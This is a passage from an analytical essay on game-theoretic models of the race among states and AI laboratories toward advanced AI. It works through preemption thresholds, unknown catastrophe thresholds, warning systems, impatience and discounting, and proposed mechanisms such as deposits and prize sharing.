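where λ is the speed at which safety research succeeds. If λ is 0.8, the chance is about 55 percent after one year and 80 percent after two. The first state to deploy pays a cost I. If its system is safe, the leader gets V minus the follower's share S, and if it is unsafe, both suffer a loss D:

leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

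A state wants to lead if the first line exceeds the second. The term (1 − π) × D appears in both and cancels, so leading is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. The survival threshold is the value of V above which deploying has a positive payoff once the state counts its own expected loss from a catastrophe:

(I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and the follower gets none of the prize. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If the prize is worth 30, the leader expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower expects −20. Each state would rather lose 6 than 20, so both race, although each would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so a worse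 catastrophe widens the range. A planner who counted the losses of both states would wait until the prize reached 62.5 in the first case and 512.5 in the second.

The pressure increases if a state considers itself more careful than its rival. If it believes its own system would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with 75 percent, it expects going first to reduce the danger. With D at 100, this lowers its preemption threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. With D at 1,000, the threshold is negative, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. This extra incentive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is strongest for those who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals. Tan cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

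### Does the danger really cancel?

The calculation treats the rival's deployment as certain. Both payoffs assume that somebody deploys now, and the only open question is who. Suppose instead that if one state waits, the other deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nothing happens and both get 0. With S at 0, leading is better only if V is above

(I + (1 − q) × (1 − π) × D) / π

With the same numbers as before, this gives the following thresholds.

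| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Threshold when D = 100 | Threshold when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **90%** | 15 | 37.5 |
| **50%** | 25 | 137.5 |
| **0%** | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The danger cancels completely only in the first row, where the rival is certain to deploy. With the larger catastrophe, even a 10 percent chance that the rival holds back triples the threshold. Tan's claim that the AI race lacks the brake of nuclear deterrence also assumes that the rival will deploy if one side waits, whereas waiting in a nuclear standoff preserves the status quo.

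Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing two situations. In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states have yet to decide whether to race, and they can restrain each other if the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's states are already racing, so each assumes the other will accelerate. That may describe a race in its last weeks, but it leaves out the chance that either side will stop, which a large D should affect.

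The model also leaves out the safety gained if the rival deploys later. If the leader holds back at year two and the rival deploys at year three, another year of safety research cuts the danger of a catastrophe from 20 to about 9 percent. With D at 100, this raises the threshold for going first from 12.5 to about 26. The danger cancels out only if the rival would deploy at the same moment and with equally safe technology.

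V follows a random path, and Tan expects recursive self-improvement to make it more volatile, but neither threshold includes V's trend or volatility. He leaves the value of waiting for better information to later research. The model can therefore show which values of AGI would lead states to race, but not how the length of a takeoff affects those values.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a less fatalistic conclusion by letting firms respond to each other. Two firms advance a technology, and only developing it is dangerous, so once both stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race must end between two limits. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is the first point at which a firm level with its rival would not gain from advancing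 further, even if the rival stood still.

For example, suppose the firms share a market, each extra year of development multiplies a firm's odds of winning a customer by 1.22, and the yearly hazard rate rises by 2 percentage points for each year of development completed. When the firms are level, a firm that advances while its rival stands still raises its profit at a rate of 10 percent a year. The hazard rate reaches 10 percent after five years, so the race ends by then, but it lasts at least about 3.4 years. Both limits come earlier when the danger is greater, the opposite of Tan's result. The firm that stops first knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If the rival finds out slowly enough, this reasoning fails, and racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium.

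### Proposals to close the range

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make the leader post a deposit and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the model, a deposit of 2D is enough to raise the preemption threshold to the planner's level. With D at 100, that means a deposit of 200 and a threshold of 62.5. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, so he sees the deposit mainly as a deterrent to smaller disasters. The second is to share the prize. If the follower receives 40 percent, the threshold also rises to 62.5, and if the two split the prize equally, neither has any reason to go first.

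Both measures need an authority that can enforce them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to do without one. A voluntary matchmaker would arrange for laboratories to share compute, data and research results. It would charge a "Pigouvian" fee for each deal, equal to the harm the deal does to others by speeding up deployment. The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research, which raises λ and lowers the survival threshold until it meets the preemption threshold.

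Kapelko's own condition shows how much this research would have to achieve. The range disappears only when

(1 − π) × D ≤ I × S / (1 − 2S)

With D at 100, I at 10 and a follower's share of 10 percent, the chance of a safe system has to reach 98.75 percent. If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is 0 and the range never closes while any danger remains. The mechanism therefore works only if the prize is already partly shared. It also fails if the share of alignment research that makes AI more capable passes a critical level, and more deals cannot fix this. In Kapelko's stricter version of the model, a very large fund is counterproductive even when that share is small.

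### Would AI followers quit?

In the stage race, a follower quits when it can see the gap, has no way to overtake the leader and gets nothing for second place. AI companies only partly meet these conditions. Released models show roughly who is ahead, but laboratories keep some of their progress secret, a new training method could let a follower take the lead, and a company that trails by months can still sell its systems. Quitting also makes more sense if catching up has become very expensive. Since an accelerating leader pulls further ahead in capability, dropouts would be more likely late in a takeoff than now.

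*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on how people behave when they trail a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, 338 of whom are in the main analysis, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

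A winner could lose all its points, with a probability equal to its share of unsafe rounds multiplied by its group's cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general appetite for risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

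The clearest pattern was imitation. After the opponent had played unsafe, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high. The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe play is weaker. If both players had just played safe, trailing by one more step raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out each person's first choice. After a participant's own unsafe move, those further ahead were instead somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. All these patterns came from exploratory analyses, not planned tests.

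The rules alone may explain some of this behaviour, without any fear of falling behind. Only a winner could lose its points, so a player who expected to lose could earn more each round by playing unsafe, at no risk. A single unsafe move was also enough to beat an opponent who always played safe. In a nine-round race, even in the 90 percent group, that one move would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Since playing cost nothing, nobody had a reason to withdraw. The experiment shows how trailing rivals play when they stay in a race, but it did not test whether they would drop out if staying cost billions.

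### States may not be able to afford to quit

A company that drops out of a race loses a prize, while a state may fear losing its independence. This difference changes the follower's decision in the stage race. Suppose A has one step left, B has two, and losing costs B 60. If a coin toss settles a tie, rushing costs B 40 and gives it an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 60, for an expected payoff of −40. Quitting gives B −60, so it rushes, although it would quit if losing cost nothing. B does better by rushing whenever losing costs more than 20, a third of the value of winning. A company that believes its rival would deploy an unsafe system may stay in for the same reason, because it counts the rival's victory as a loss.

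Better information may not calm such a follower. Tan expects reliable monitoring to help early on, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a follower that sees its rival about to deploy may release its own unsafe system first, which Tan calls "breakout".

A follower can also sabotage the leader instead of trying to catch up. Suppose sabotage would reduce B's payoff by 15 and have a 60 percent chance of halting A's project for good. B's expected payoff would then be −39, slightly better than from rushing, even if B never won the prize itself. With three steps left, B could not even tie by rushing, and sabotage would be the only choice better than accepting defeat. The example leaves out retaliation, which a real state would have to consider. But as acceleration widens the gap, more followers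 become unable to catch up, and the payoff they would give up to attempt sabotage need not increase.

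## How should rivals act when no one knows where the threshold is?

In the stage race, each laboratory could count the steps left to the finish. AI developers can't, because nobody knows what level of capability marks the self-improvement threshold. The control threshold, beyond which people lose control of the systems they build, is also unknown. Crossing the self-improvement threshold would bring the prize and crossing the control threshold would bring the disaster, so the two uncertainties push a developer in opposite directions. The thresholds could be far apart or coincide. In the most extreme case that Fudenberg and Koh mention in *Racing to Ruin*, AI passes an unknown level, improves itself rapidly and causes extinction.

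### From a belief to a hazard

Suppose capability rises in equal steps. What matters for the next decision is the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step has:

chance of crossing = chance that the threshold lies within the next step / chance that it lies anywhere ahead

The table applies this to three beliefs, all of which put the chance at 10 percent for the first step.

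| Levels already passed | Exponential belief | Even belief over ten levels | Long-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **3** | 10% | 14% | 8% |
| **5** | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| **9** | 10% | 100% | 5% |

With an exponential belief, the chance that the next step reaches the threshold stays the same however many levels the developer has passed. With an even belief, the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of ten levels, so the chance rises with each level passed. With the long-tailed belief, the chance that the threshold lies beyond level n is 9 / (9 + n). A developer would hold this kind of belief if it thought that every step carried the same chance but didn't know how large that chance was. Each uneventful step is then evidence that the chance is small.

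If each step toward the self-improvement threshold costs 1 and crossing it is worth 16, the first step has an expected value of 1.6 under any of the beliefs. Under the exponential belief, that value never changes, so the developer keeps spending at the same rate until it crosses. Under the even belief, the value of a step rises to 3.2 after five failures, so the developer has reason to speed up. Under the long-tailed belief, it falls to 1 after six failures, which only equals the cost, so the developer may as well quit.

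The effects reverse for the control threshold. Suppose each safe step raises a company's value by 15 percent and crossing the threshold destroys the company. A step is then worth taking if the chance of crossing is below 13 percent. A company with the even belief stops after three steps, having run a total risk of 30 percent. A company with the exponential belief never chooses to stop, and has a 65 percent chance of ruin within ten steps. A company with the long-tailed belief also keeps going, with growing confidence, and has a 53 percent chance of ruin within ten steps.

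With a long tail, a company may refuse an early step but accept a later one. If a step adds only 8 percent, a company that looks one step ahead will take it only if the chance of crossing the threshold is below 7.4 percent. It would refuse the first step, but if it had already passed four levels safely, it would take the fifth.

Gan's calibrated takeoff is closer to the even belief than to the others, since three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. The first fifteen months carry a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer that gets through them unharmed still faces a 65 percent chance, compared with 75 percent at the start. Only half of the total danger is step hazard, the kind an unknown threshold would produce.

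### What safe progress teaches

If the threshold is the same for everyone, only the developer at the frontier learns anything about where it is. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) studies the manager of a natural resource that collapses if reserves fall below an unknown level. As long as reserves stay above their historic minimum, the manager runs no risk of crossing that level and learns nothing new about it. Similarly, a follower in an AI race that repeats the leader's progress does not risk crossing the threshold and learns nothing about it, provided that its systems resemble the leader's closely enough to share the same threshold.

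How far rivals explore also depends on the value of what they already have. In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert finds that users of a shared resource experiment more when the level of use they know to be safe is worth less. If it is worth little enough, the only equilibrium is to exhaust the resource at once. A company with a profitable business at today's capability therefore has more reason to stay there than one that is losing money. Diekert also finds that experimentation may be gradual if the damage depends on how far the users overshoot. If the disaster is equally bad however far they go, small steps don't limit the damage, and five steps of one are exactly as likely to cross the threshold as one step of five.

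*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) assumes that crossing the threshold only makes a catastrophe more likely. Safe progress is then even weaker evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its newest system is past the control threshold, and that beyond that threshold a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening each year. One year without a catastrophe lowers the first probability only to 44 percent, and five such years lower it to 25 percent. A takeoff of a year or two would be over before the developer learned much.

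### When rivals lose heart

The patent-race literature has studied a similar problem, in which firms don't know how hard the invention is. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, found that as time passes without success, firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race.

Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, derives a simple rule for a race in which the invention may be impossible:

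effort = belief that the invention is possible × effort if the firm were certain

If rivals are at first 80 percent sure that an invention is possible, their belief falls as their research fails to find it. Once they have together done enough research to have a 63 percent chance of finding the invention if it is possible, they are only 60 percent sure. After twice as much research, they are 35 percent sure. More rivals get through this research faster, so they also become pessimistic sooner. In Hussain's formulas, each of four firms at first works 29 percent harder than each of two would. In the long run, each of the four works half as hard as each of two would, and total effort is the same however many firms there are.

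Effort never reaches zero in this model because the prize's present value stays constant while later costs are discounted. Firms eventually quit if they also pay a fixed cost for as long as they stay in the race, as in Malueg and Tsutsui's model. AI companies with enormous running costs look more like the firms that quit.

Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989, two scientists in Utah announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and research shrank to a small, steady level. AI developers, by contrast, have so far seen progress that supports their hopes. The model suggests that a long plateau would slow the race without any agreement, though a company might take the plateau as a reason to change its methods.

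According to *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), failure makes a researcher doubt the current approach and want to try another. But the problem may simply be hard, in which case any valid approach would take longer to work, and this is a reason to persist.

A rival's success can also encourage the firm behind. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) points out that when a rival completes an intermediate stage, its lead makes the other firm less likely to win, but the other firm also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. Suppose B thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of being possible and expects to win half the time if it is, so its chance of winning is 15 percent. A then passes the hard stage, which shows B that the project is possible. Even if B now has only a 20 percent chance of beating A, it has more reason to continue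 than before. If B had initially thought the project was 60 percent likely to be possible, its chance of winning would have fallen from 30 to 20 percent, and it might have given up.

The first company to demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration would show its rivals that such acceleration is possible. This signal weakens the earlier result that a follower quits as soon as the leader gets a step ahead. Choi thinks it might help explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations.

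More competition doesn't always make a doubtful invention more likely, either. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) analyses a project whose first stage may be impossible. If that stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, one firm working alone is more likely to complete the whole project than two competing firms.

### Racing to ruin

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why firms with such preferences would keep racing.

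In their two-firm model, as before, the danger ends once both firms have stopped. The firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and the hazard depends only on how far the leader has gone, as if disaster struck at an unknown level of technology. A constant hazard corresponds to the exponential belief, and a rising hazard to beliefs such as the even one. The model assumes that the hazard never falls as the firms advance, so it excludes the long-tailed belief, under which a firm has less and less reason to stop.

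A firm whose rival stands still gains by continuing as long as

rate at which its own advance raises its profit > hazard rate

Suppose a firm's own advance raises the value of its customers by 10 percent a year, and each year of lead multiplies its odds of winning a customer by 1.35. Its profit then rises at a yearly rate of 10 percent plus 30 percent times the rival's market share. The hazard rate of crossing the threshold starts at 2 percent a year and grows by about half each year, so the firms think there is an even chance that the threshold lies within the first 6.7 years of development.

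| Who decides when to stop | Stops after | Hazard rate by then | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both firms, acting as one** | 4.0 years | 10% | 18% |
| **A firm whose rival never advanced** | 5.1 years | 15% | 28% |
| **A firm that treats a level rival as frozen** | 6.3 years | 25% | 44% |

If the firms acted as one, they would ignore the contest for customers, since neither gains market share when both advance, and they would stop when the hazard rate reached 10 percent. Competing firms always go at least as far as the firm in the middle row, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist. The last firm to stop faces a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's rival, and in this model a stronger rival makes further progress more rewarding because there are more customers to win back.

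The last row gives the upper limit. The firm in that row always believes its rival is about to stop, which exaggerates what it can gain by continuing. Even so, it wants to stop after 6.3 years.

Real firms stop by then because each can see what the other does. If one firm has already stopped, the other gains nothing by continuing past the upper limit of 6.3 years, so it stops too. If both are still active, either can stop knowing that its rival will notice and follow at once, permanently ending the danger. Continuing is worse than stopping even if the rival stands still, and worse again if the rival keeps advancing. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each expects the remaining ones to stop in turn. The race therefore ends either with both firms stopping together at the upper limit, or with the firms stopping at different times and the later one stopping before the limit.

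Even with perfect observation, the firms may run a 44 percent chance of disaster, more than twice what they would choose together. If the hazard rate were twice as high at every level, the upper limit would come sooner, after 4.6 years, but the chance of disaster would still be 41 percent.

If the hazard were constant, the upper limit would depend only on whether the hazard rate was high enough. A rate of 30 percent a year would reduce the limit to zero, while a rate of 20 percent would leave no upper limit.

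The results also change if the danger persists after the firms stop, as state hazard would. A firm then compares the gain from advancing with

growth of the hazard rate / (discount rate + hazard rate)

With a 5 percent discount rate, the upper limit in the example comes after 3.6 years. Adding a permanent danger of 5 percent a year at every level moves it to 5.3 years. The firms race for longer in the more dangerous world because they have less of a future to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call the "nothing left to lose" effect.

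### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If a firm stops first and its rival is slow to notice, the firm loses customers to the rival, which is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. For the two firms just after the upper limit, each firm's own advance raises its profit by 25 percent a year and its rival's advance lowers it by 15 percent. The hazard rate is 30 percent and the discount rate is 12 percent. If these figures stay constant, then by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing until disaster is an equilibrium when a firm needs more than 6.7 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

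That is a very long time, so slow detection alone seems a minor problem. Each firm would rather stop second, so both continue a little past the upper limit. Shorter delays do less harm because the maximum average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Doubts about the rival are more serious. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If firms notice a stop at once, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the chance that the rival is rational is at least 21 percent. If they notice after an average delay of one year, the minimum is 33 percent. Above the minimum, racing can still happen, but less often. If the chance is 60 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 11 percent.

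Better monitoring can make matters worse before it improves them. Fudenberg and Koh show this with a more dangerous example, in which disaster strikes racing firms after a year on average and a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| **More than 2.3 years** | Rational firms stop together at once, or race until disaster |
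| **7 months to 2.3 years** | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| **Less than 7 months** | Stopping first pays, so rational firms may stop |

When news travels slowly, a firm loses too much by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so two rational firms can stop on an agreed date. Faster news reduces that loss enough that both firms are tempted to wait, and the agreement collapses. A firm that stops first gets a quick enough response to justify the risk only when news travels faster still.

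All of these results depend on firms being unable to resume once they stop. A firm that could resume could also threaten to, which would change which outcomes rivals can sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a separate model with reversible speeds. *Racing to Ruin* also assumes that both firms know the hazard at each level, so they agree on how likely the next step is to cross the threshold. Rivals who disagreed about that probability would have different reasons to stop.

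### How wide the uncertainty is

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the evidence in early 2026, some leaders of frontier laboratories expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on compute trends gave dates in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

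Definitions explain part of this spread, but Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation who look at the same data reach very different conclusions. Automated AI research could also arrive well before machines can do every job. OpenAI is targeting March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. None of these dates shows where the control threshold lies.

A developer that takes the whole range of forecasts seriously has a long-tailed belief about when the self-improvement threshold will be crossed. Suppose it gives equal weight to two exponential forecasts, one with a median of three years and the other with a median of 21. It should put the chance of crossing within the next year at 12 percent. If five years pass without a crossing, the chance for the following year falls to 8 percent, and after ten years to 5 percent, because the longer forecast looks increasingly likely to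 be right. Such a developer has the strongest reason to race now, while it still thinks the shorter forecast might be correct.

### Would warning signs arrive in time?

Better evidence could narrow the range before the rivals reach either threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should make planners abandon long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They consider research automation the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

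Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows how hard such a trigger is to apply. In August 2026, Claude led well under half of the research but did at least large portions of the task in far more than half, so whether the trigger has gone off depends on what "substantially" means. Nearly all of the rise in the share that Claude led came within six months, so a yearly review could have missed it. Sarma and colleagues also expect annual assessments to be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. The laboratories are best placed to track the indicator, but each has reason not to publish figures that might help rivals or invite regulation.

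Even a well-measured indicator leaves the self-improvement threshold uncertain, because the growth curves on either side of it start out almost the same.

Warnings about the control threshold are harder to calibrate. The University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions* describes how a warning system would work for a fishery. A scientific agency monitors the fish population, calculates an indicator of how close it is to collapse, and alerts decision-makers when the indicator passes a trigger value. Suppose an AI developer had a similar system that caught 80 percent of the steps that would cross the threshold and raised a false alarm on 20 percent of the safe ones. If the estimated chance of crossing was 10 percent beforehand, it would rise to 31 percent after an alarm and fall below 3 percent without one. A developer that accepts a chance of up to 13 percent would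 stop after an alarm and otherwise continue.

A company could learn a warning system's detection rates only from past crossings of the threshold, and there have been none for loss of control over advanced AI. If it overestimated the system's reliability, it would take more risk than it should when no alarm sounded. If only one rival saw or believed an alarm, that firm would also face the problem of stopping first.

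A regulator might therefore have to set rules before the evidence comes in. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem for a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below roughly 1 percent and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the limit. At Gan's assumed productivity, bringing it down would take about 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. The project can last at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

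Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original full-speed development path. Compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend more of the rest on safety. This policy requires safety research to be at least about 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The calculation treats the hazard at each capability as known. A regulator that is also unsure where the control threshold lies would need a larger margin.

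## Does impatience make rivals race harder?

Impatience can speed up a race or slow it down, depending on what a laboratory gives up to go faster. If it spends money today for a prize it will collect years later, impatience makes it spend less. If it instead accepts a higher risk of disaster, impatience makes it go faster.

### Paying with money or with risk

Suppose laboratories A and B spend money today on a race for a prize of 100, which the winner collects in T years. A spends x, B spends y, and A wins with probability x / (x + y). At a discount rate of r, the prize is worth P = 100 × e^(−rT) today, and A chooses x to maximise

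P × x / (x + y) − x

A laboratory gains from spending more until P × y / (x + y)^2 falls to 1. The laboratories are identical, so x = y and each spends P/4. A higher discount rate lowers this spending. If the prize is five years away, each spends 21.5 at a discount rate of 3 percent a year but 7.2 at 25 percent. In the classic patent races, firms also spend research money to go faster, so this effect is always present.

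Suppose that speed costs no money but adds danger. A prize V that arrives at T after a total hazard H is worth V × e^(−H − rT), where r is the monthly discount rate. Arriving a month earlier raises this value by a factor of e^r, and the extra hazard lowers it by a factor of e^(−extra hazard). The laboratory therefore speeds up as long as saving a month adds less than r to the total hazard. The distance to the prize doesn't affect this choice, because discounting shrinks the prize the laboratory might lose by the same factor as the prize it hopes to win. A more impatient laboratory has a higher r, so it gains more from getting the prize sooner and accepts more hazard to save a month.

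In practice, a laboratory buys chips now, and these both bring the prize forward and improve its chance of winning. In the baseline race of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds enough to raise its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. The most it would pay today for that month is then

(r + 0.025) × V × e^(−rT)

Impatience raises the first factor and lowers the last. With V at 100, the result depends on how far away the prize is.

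| Prize arrives in | Patient laboratory (0.25% a month) | Impatient laboratory (2.1% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| **18 months** | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| **5 years** | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| **10 years** | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Patient and impatient laboratories would pay the same if the prize were about 28 months away. On these figures, impatience makes laboratories spend more in a fast takeoff and less in a slow one.

### Turning a short horizon into a discount rate

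A leader who may soon lose office, or control of a company, has reason to discount gains that would come later. If the chance of losing power is 25 percent a year and the leader cares nothing for what follows, this is equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.1 percent a month, or 2.4 percent if 25 percent is the compounded chance over a full year. An ordinary annual rate of 3 percent is only 0.25 percent a month.

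Impatience raises the racing hurdle, which is the cut in total hazard that makes a competing laboratory accept another month of delay. With three laboratories, the hurdle equals three times the monthly discount rate plus a contest term of 7.5 percent. The table applies this formula to four discount rates, two of which come from *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). Models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent a year, while a meta-analysis of experiments puts the average individual's rate at about 33 percent, with massive uncertainty.

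| Source of the discount rate | Per year | Per month | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gan's baseline** | 3% | 0.25% | 8.3% |
| **Models of whole economies** | 5% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| **Leader with a 25% yearly chance of losing power** | 25% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| **Average person in experiments** | 33% | 2.75% | 15.8% |

At ordinary discount rates, the contest term makes up about nine tenths of the hurdle, so impatience hardly matters. For the insecure leader, the contest term still makes up slightly more than half. The contest and impatience terms would be equal at a discount rate of 30 percent a year.

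In Gan's calibration, a hurdle rate of 13.8 percent would lead laboratories to devote 95 percent of their compute to research, the maximum in the model, and raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. The increase is small because the baseline race is already so fast. Impatience would matter far more if the prize were a lottery. Three patient laboratories would then face a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, while three run by insecure leaders, with a hurdle rate of 6.3 percent, would face a chance between 53 and 75 percent.

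Impatience also matters more if AI is less dangerous than the baseline assumes. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the contest term needed to explain the same race falls to about 1 percent. Insecure leaders would then raise the hurdle from 1.7 to about 7.2 percent.

The direction of all these effects depends on the assumption that Gan's laboratories get no value from serving customers during the takeoff. They therefore give up nothing today by using compute for research. If they valued current revenue, an impatient laboratory might move chips from research to customers and slow down. The calculation also assumes that a leader's chance of losing power doesn't depend on the race. If boards dismiss chief executives for falling behind, nobody's job becomes safer when all laboratories speed up together, and the reward for relative position makes the contest term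 larger.

### Living long enough to benefit

Mortality gives everyone a limited horizon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years.

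Waiting can still be better if safety research is making progress. Let m be the yearly death rate before the launch and n the rate afterwards. The risk of a launch today is p, and it falls at rate λ. The best delay is

(1/λ) × ln(p × (m + r + λ) / (m − n))

or zero if this is negative. A higher discount rate r lengthens the delay. Most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so discounting shrinks the gain from a successful launch much more than the loss from a failed one, which would cost people the years just ahead.

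The effect can reverse if superintelligence also makes life much better, because impatient people then want the better life to start soon. The next table gives the best delay from Bostrom's formulas when the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Discount rate | Life afterwards is as good as now | Life afterwards is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 9.4 years | 9.1 years |
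| **3%** | 11.3 years | 4.1 years |
| **5%** | 12.5 years | 2.4 years |

In this example, the reversal occurs even when life afterwards is only twice as good, with a 3 percent rate shortening the delay from 9.2 years to 6.7. The result therefore depends heavily on how much people care about quality of life. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People with such preferences may be closer to the middle column than to the last one, although a year of excellent health is far less than Bostrom imagines superintelligence would offer.

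Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. In the same example, with no discounting and no change in quality of life, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years.

Mortality alone adds little pressure to race. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 0.2 percent a month, which would raise the hurdle for three laboratories by about 0.6 points. For a leader with a life expectancy of ten years, the increase would be 2.5 points. Bostrom also describes what people should prefer, which is not evidence of what motivates the people who run laboratories.

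Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker and no rivals, and he doesn't claim it supports any particular policy. He sums up his tentative advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety research can work on the actual system. He also describes a kind of impatience that could delay the launch indefinitely. People often give far more weight to the next few minutes than to the next few years. The danger of a launch is immediate and most of its benefits come later, so a decision-maker could keep putting it off, like a swimmer avoiding cold water. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer might do it.

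In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's forum version worried that people would quote it as a general case for speed, although its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Someone replied by defending the paper as one part of a fuller view.

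### Elections and investors

A constant discount rate describes a leader who could lose power at any time, but elections are held on known dates. Suppose a government counts a successful takeoff only if it comes before an election two years away. In Gan's calibration, a 22-month takeoff has a 66 percent chance of catastrophe and a 30-month takeoff has a 47 percent chance. The government would choose the 22-month takeoff because the safer one would finish after the election. If the election were three years away, it would choose the safer one. An electoral deadline therefore speeds up a race only if the safer takeoff would narrowly miss it.

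The claim that politicians would treat AI this way is conjecture. They may also fear a visible accident before the vote, and that fear would make them more cautious. Governments can neglect extinction risk even without an election. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh says this underinvestment happens partly because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

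Investors affect both sides of the calculation. A required return of 15 percent a year is equivalent to a discount rate of 1.25 percent a month, which would raise the racing hurdle from 8.3 to 11.3 percent. But investors also pay for the chips, and a high required return makes a distant prize less worth funding. A stock-market listing could add pressure both to release products early and to cut research that lowers the next quarter's profit. Which pressure would be stronger at an AI company is again conjecture.

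### Growth against extinction

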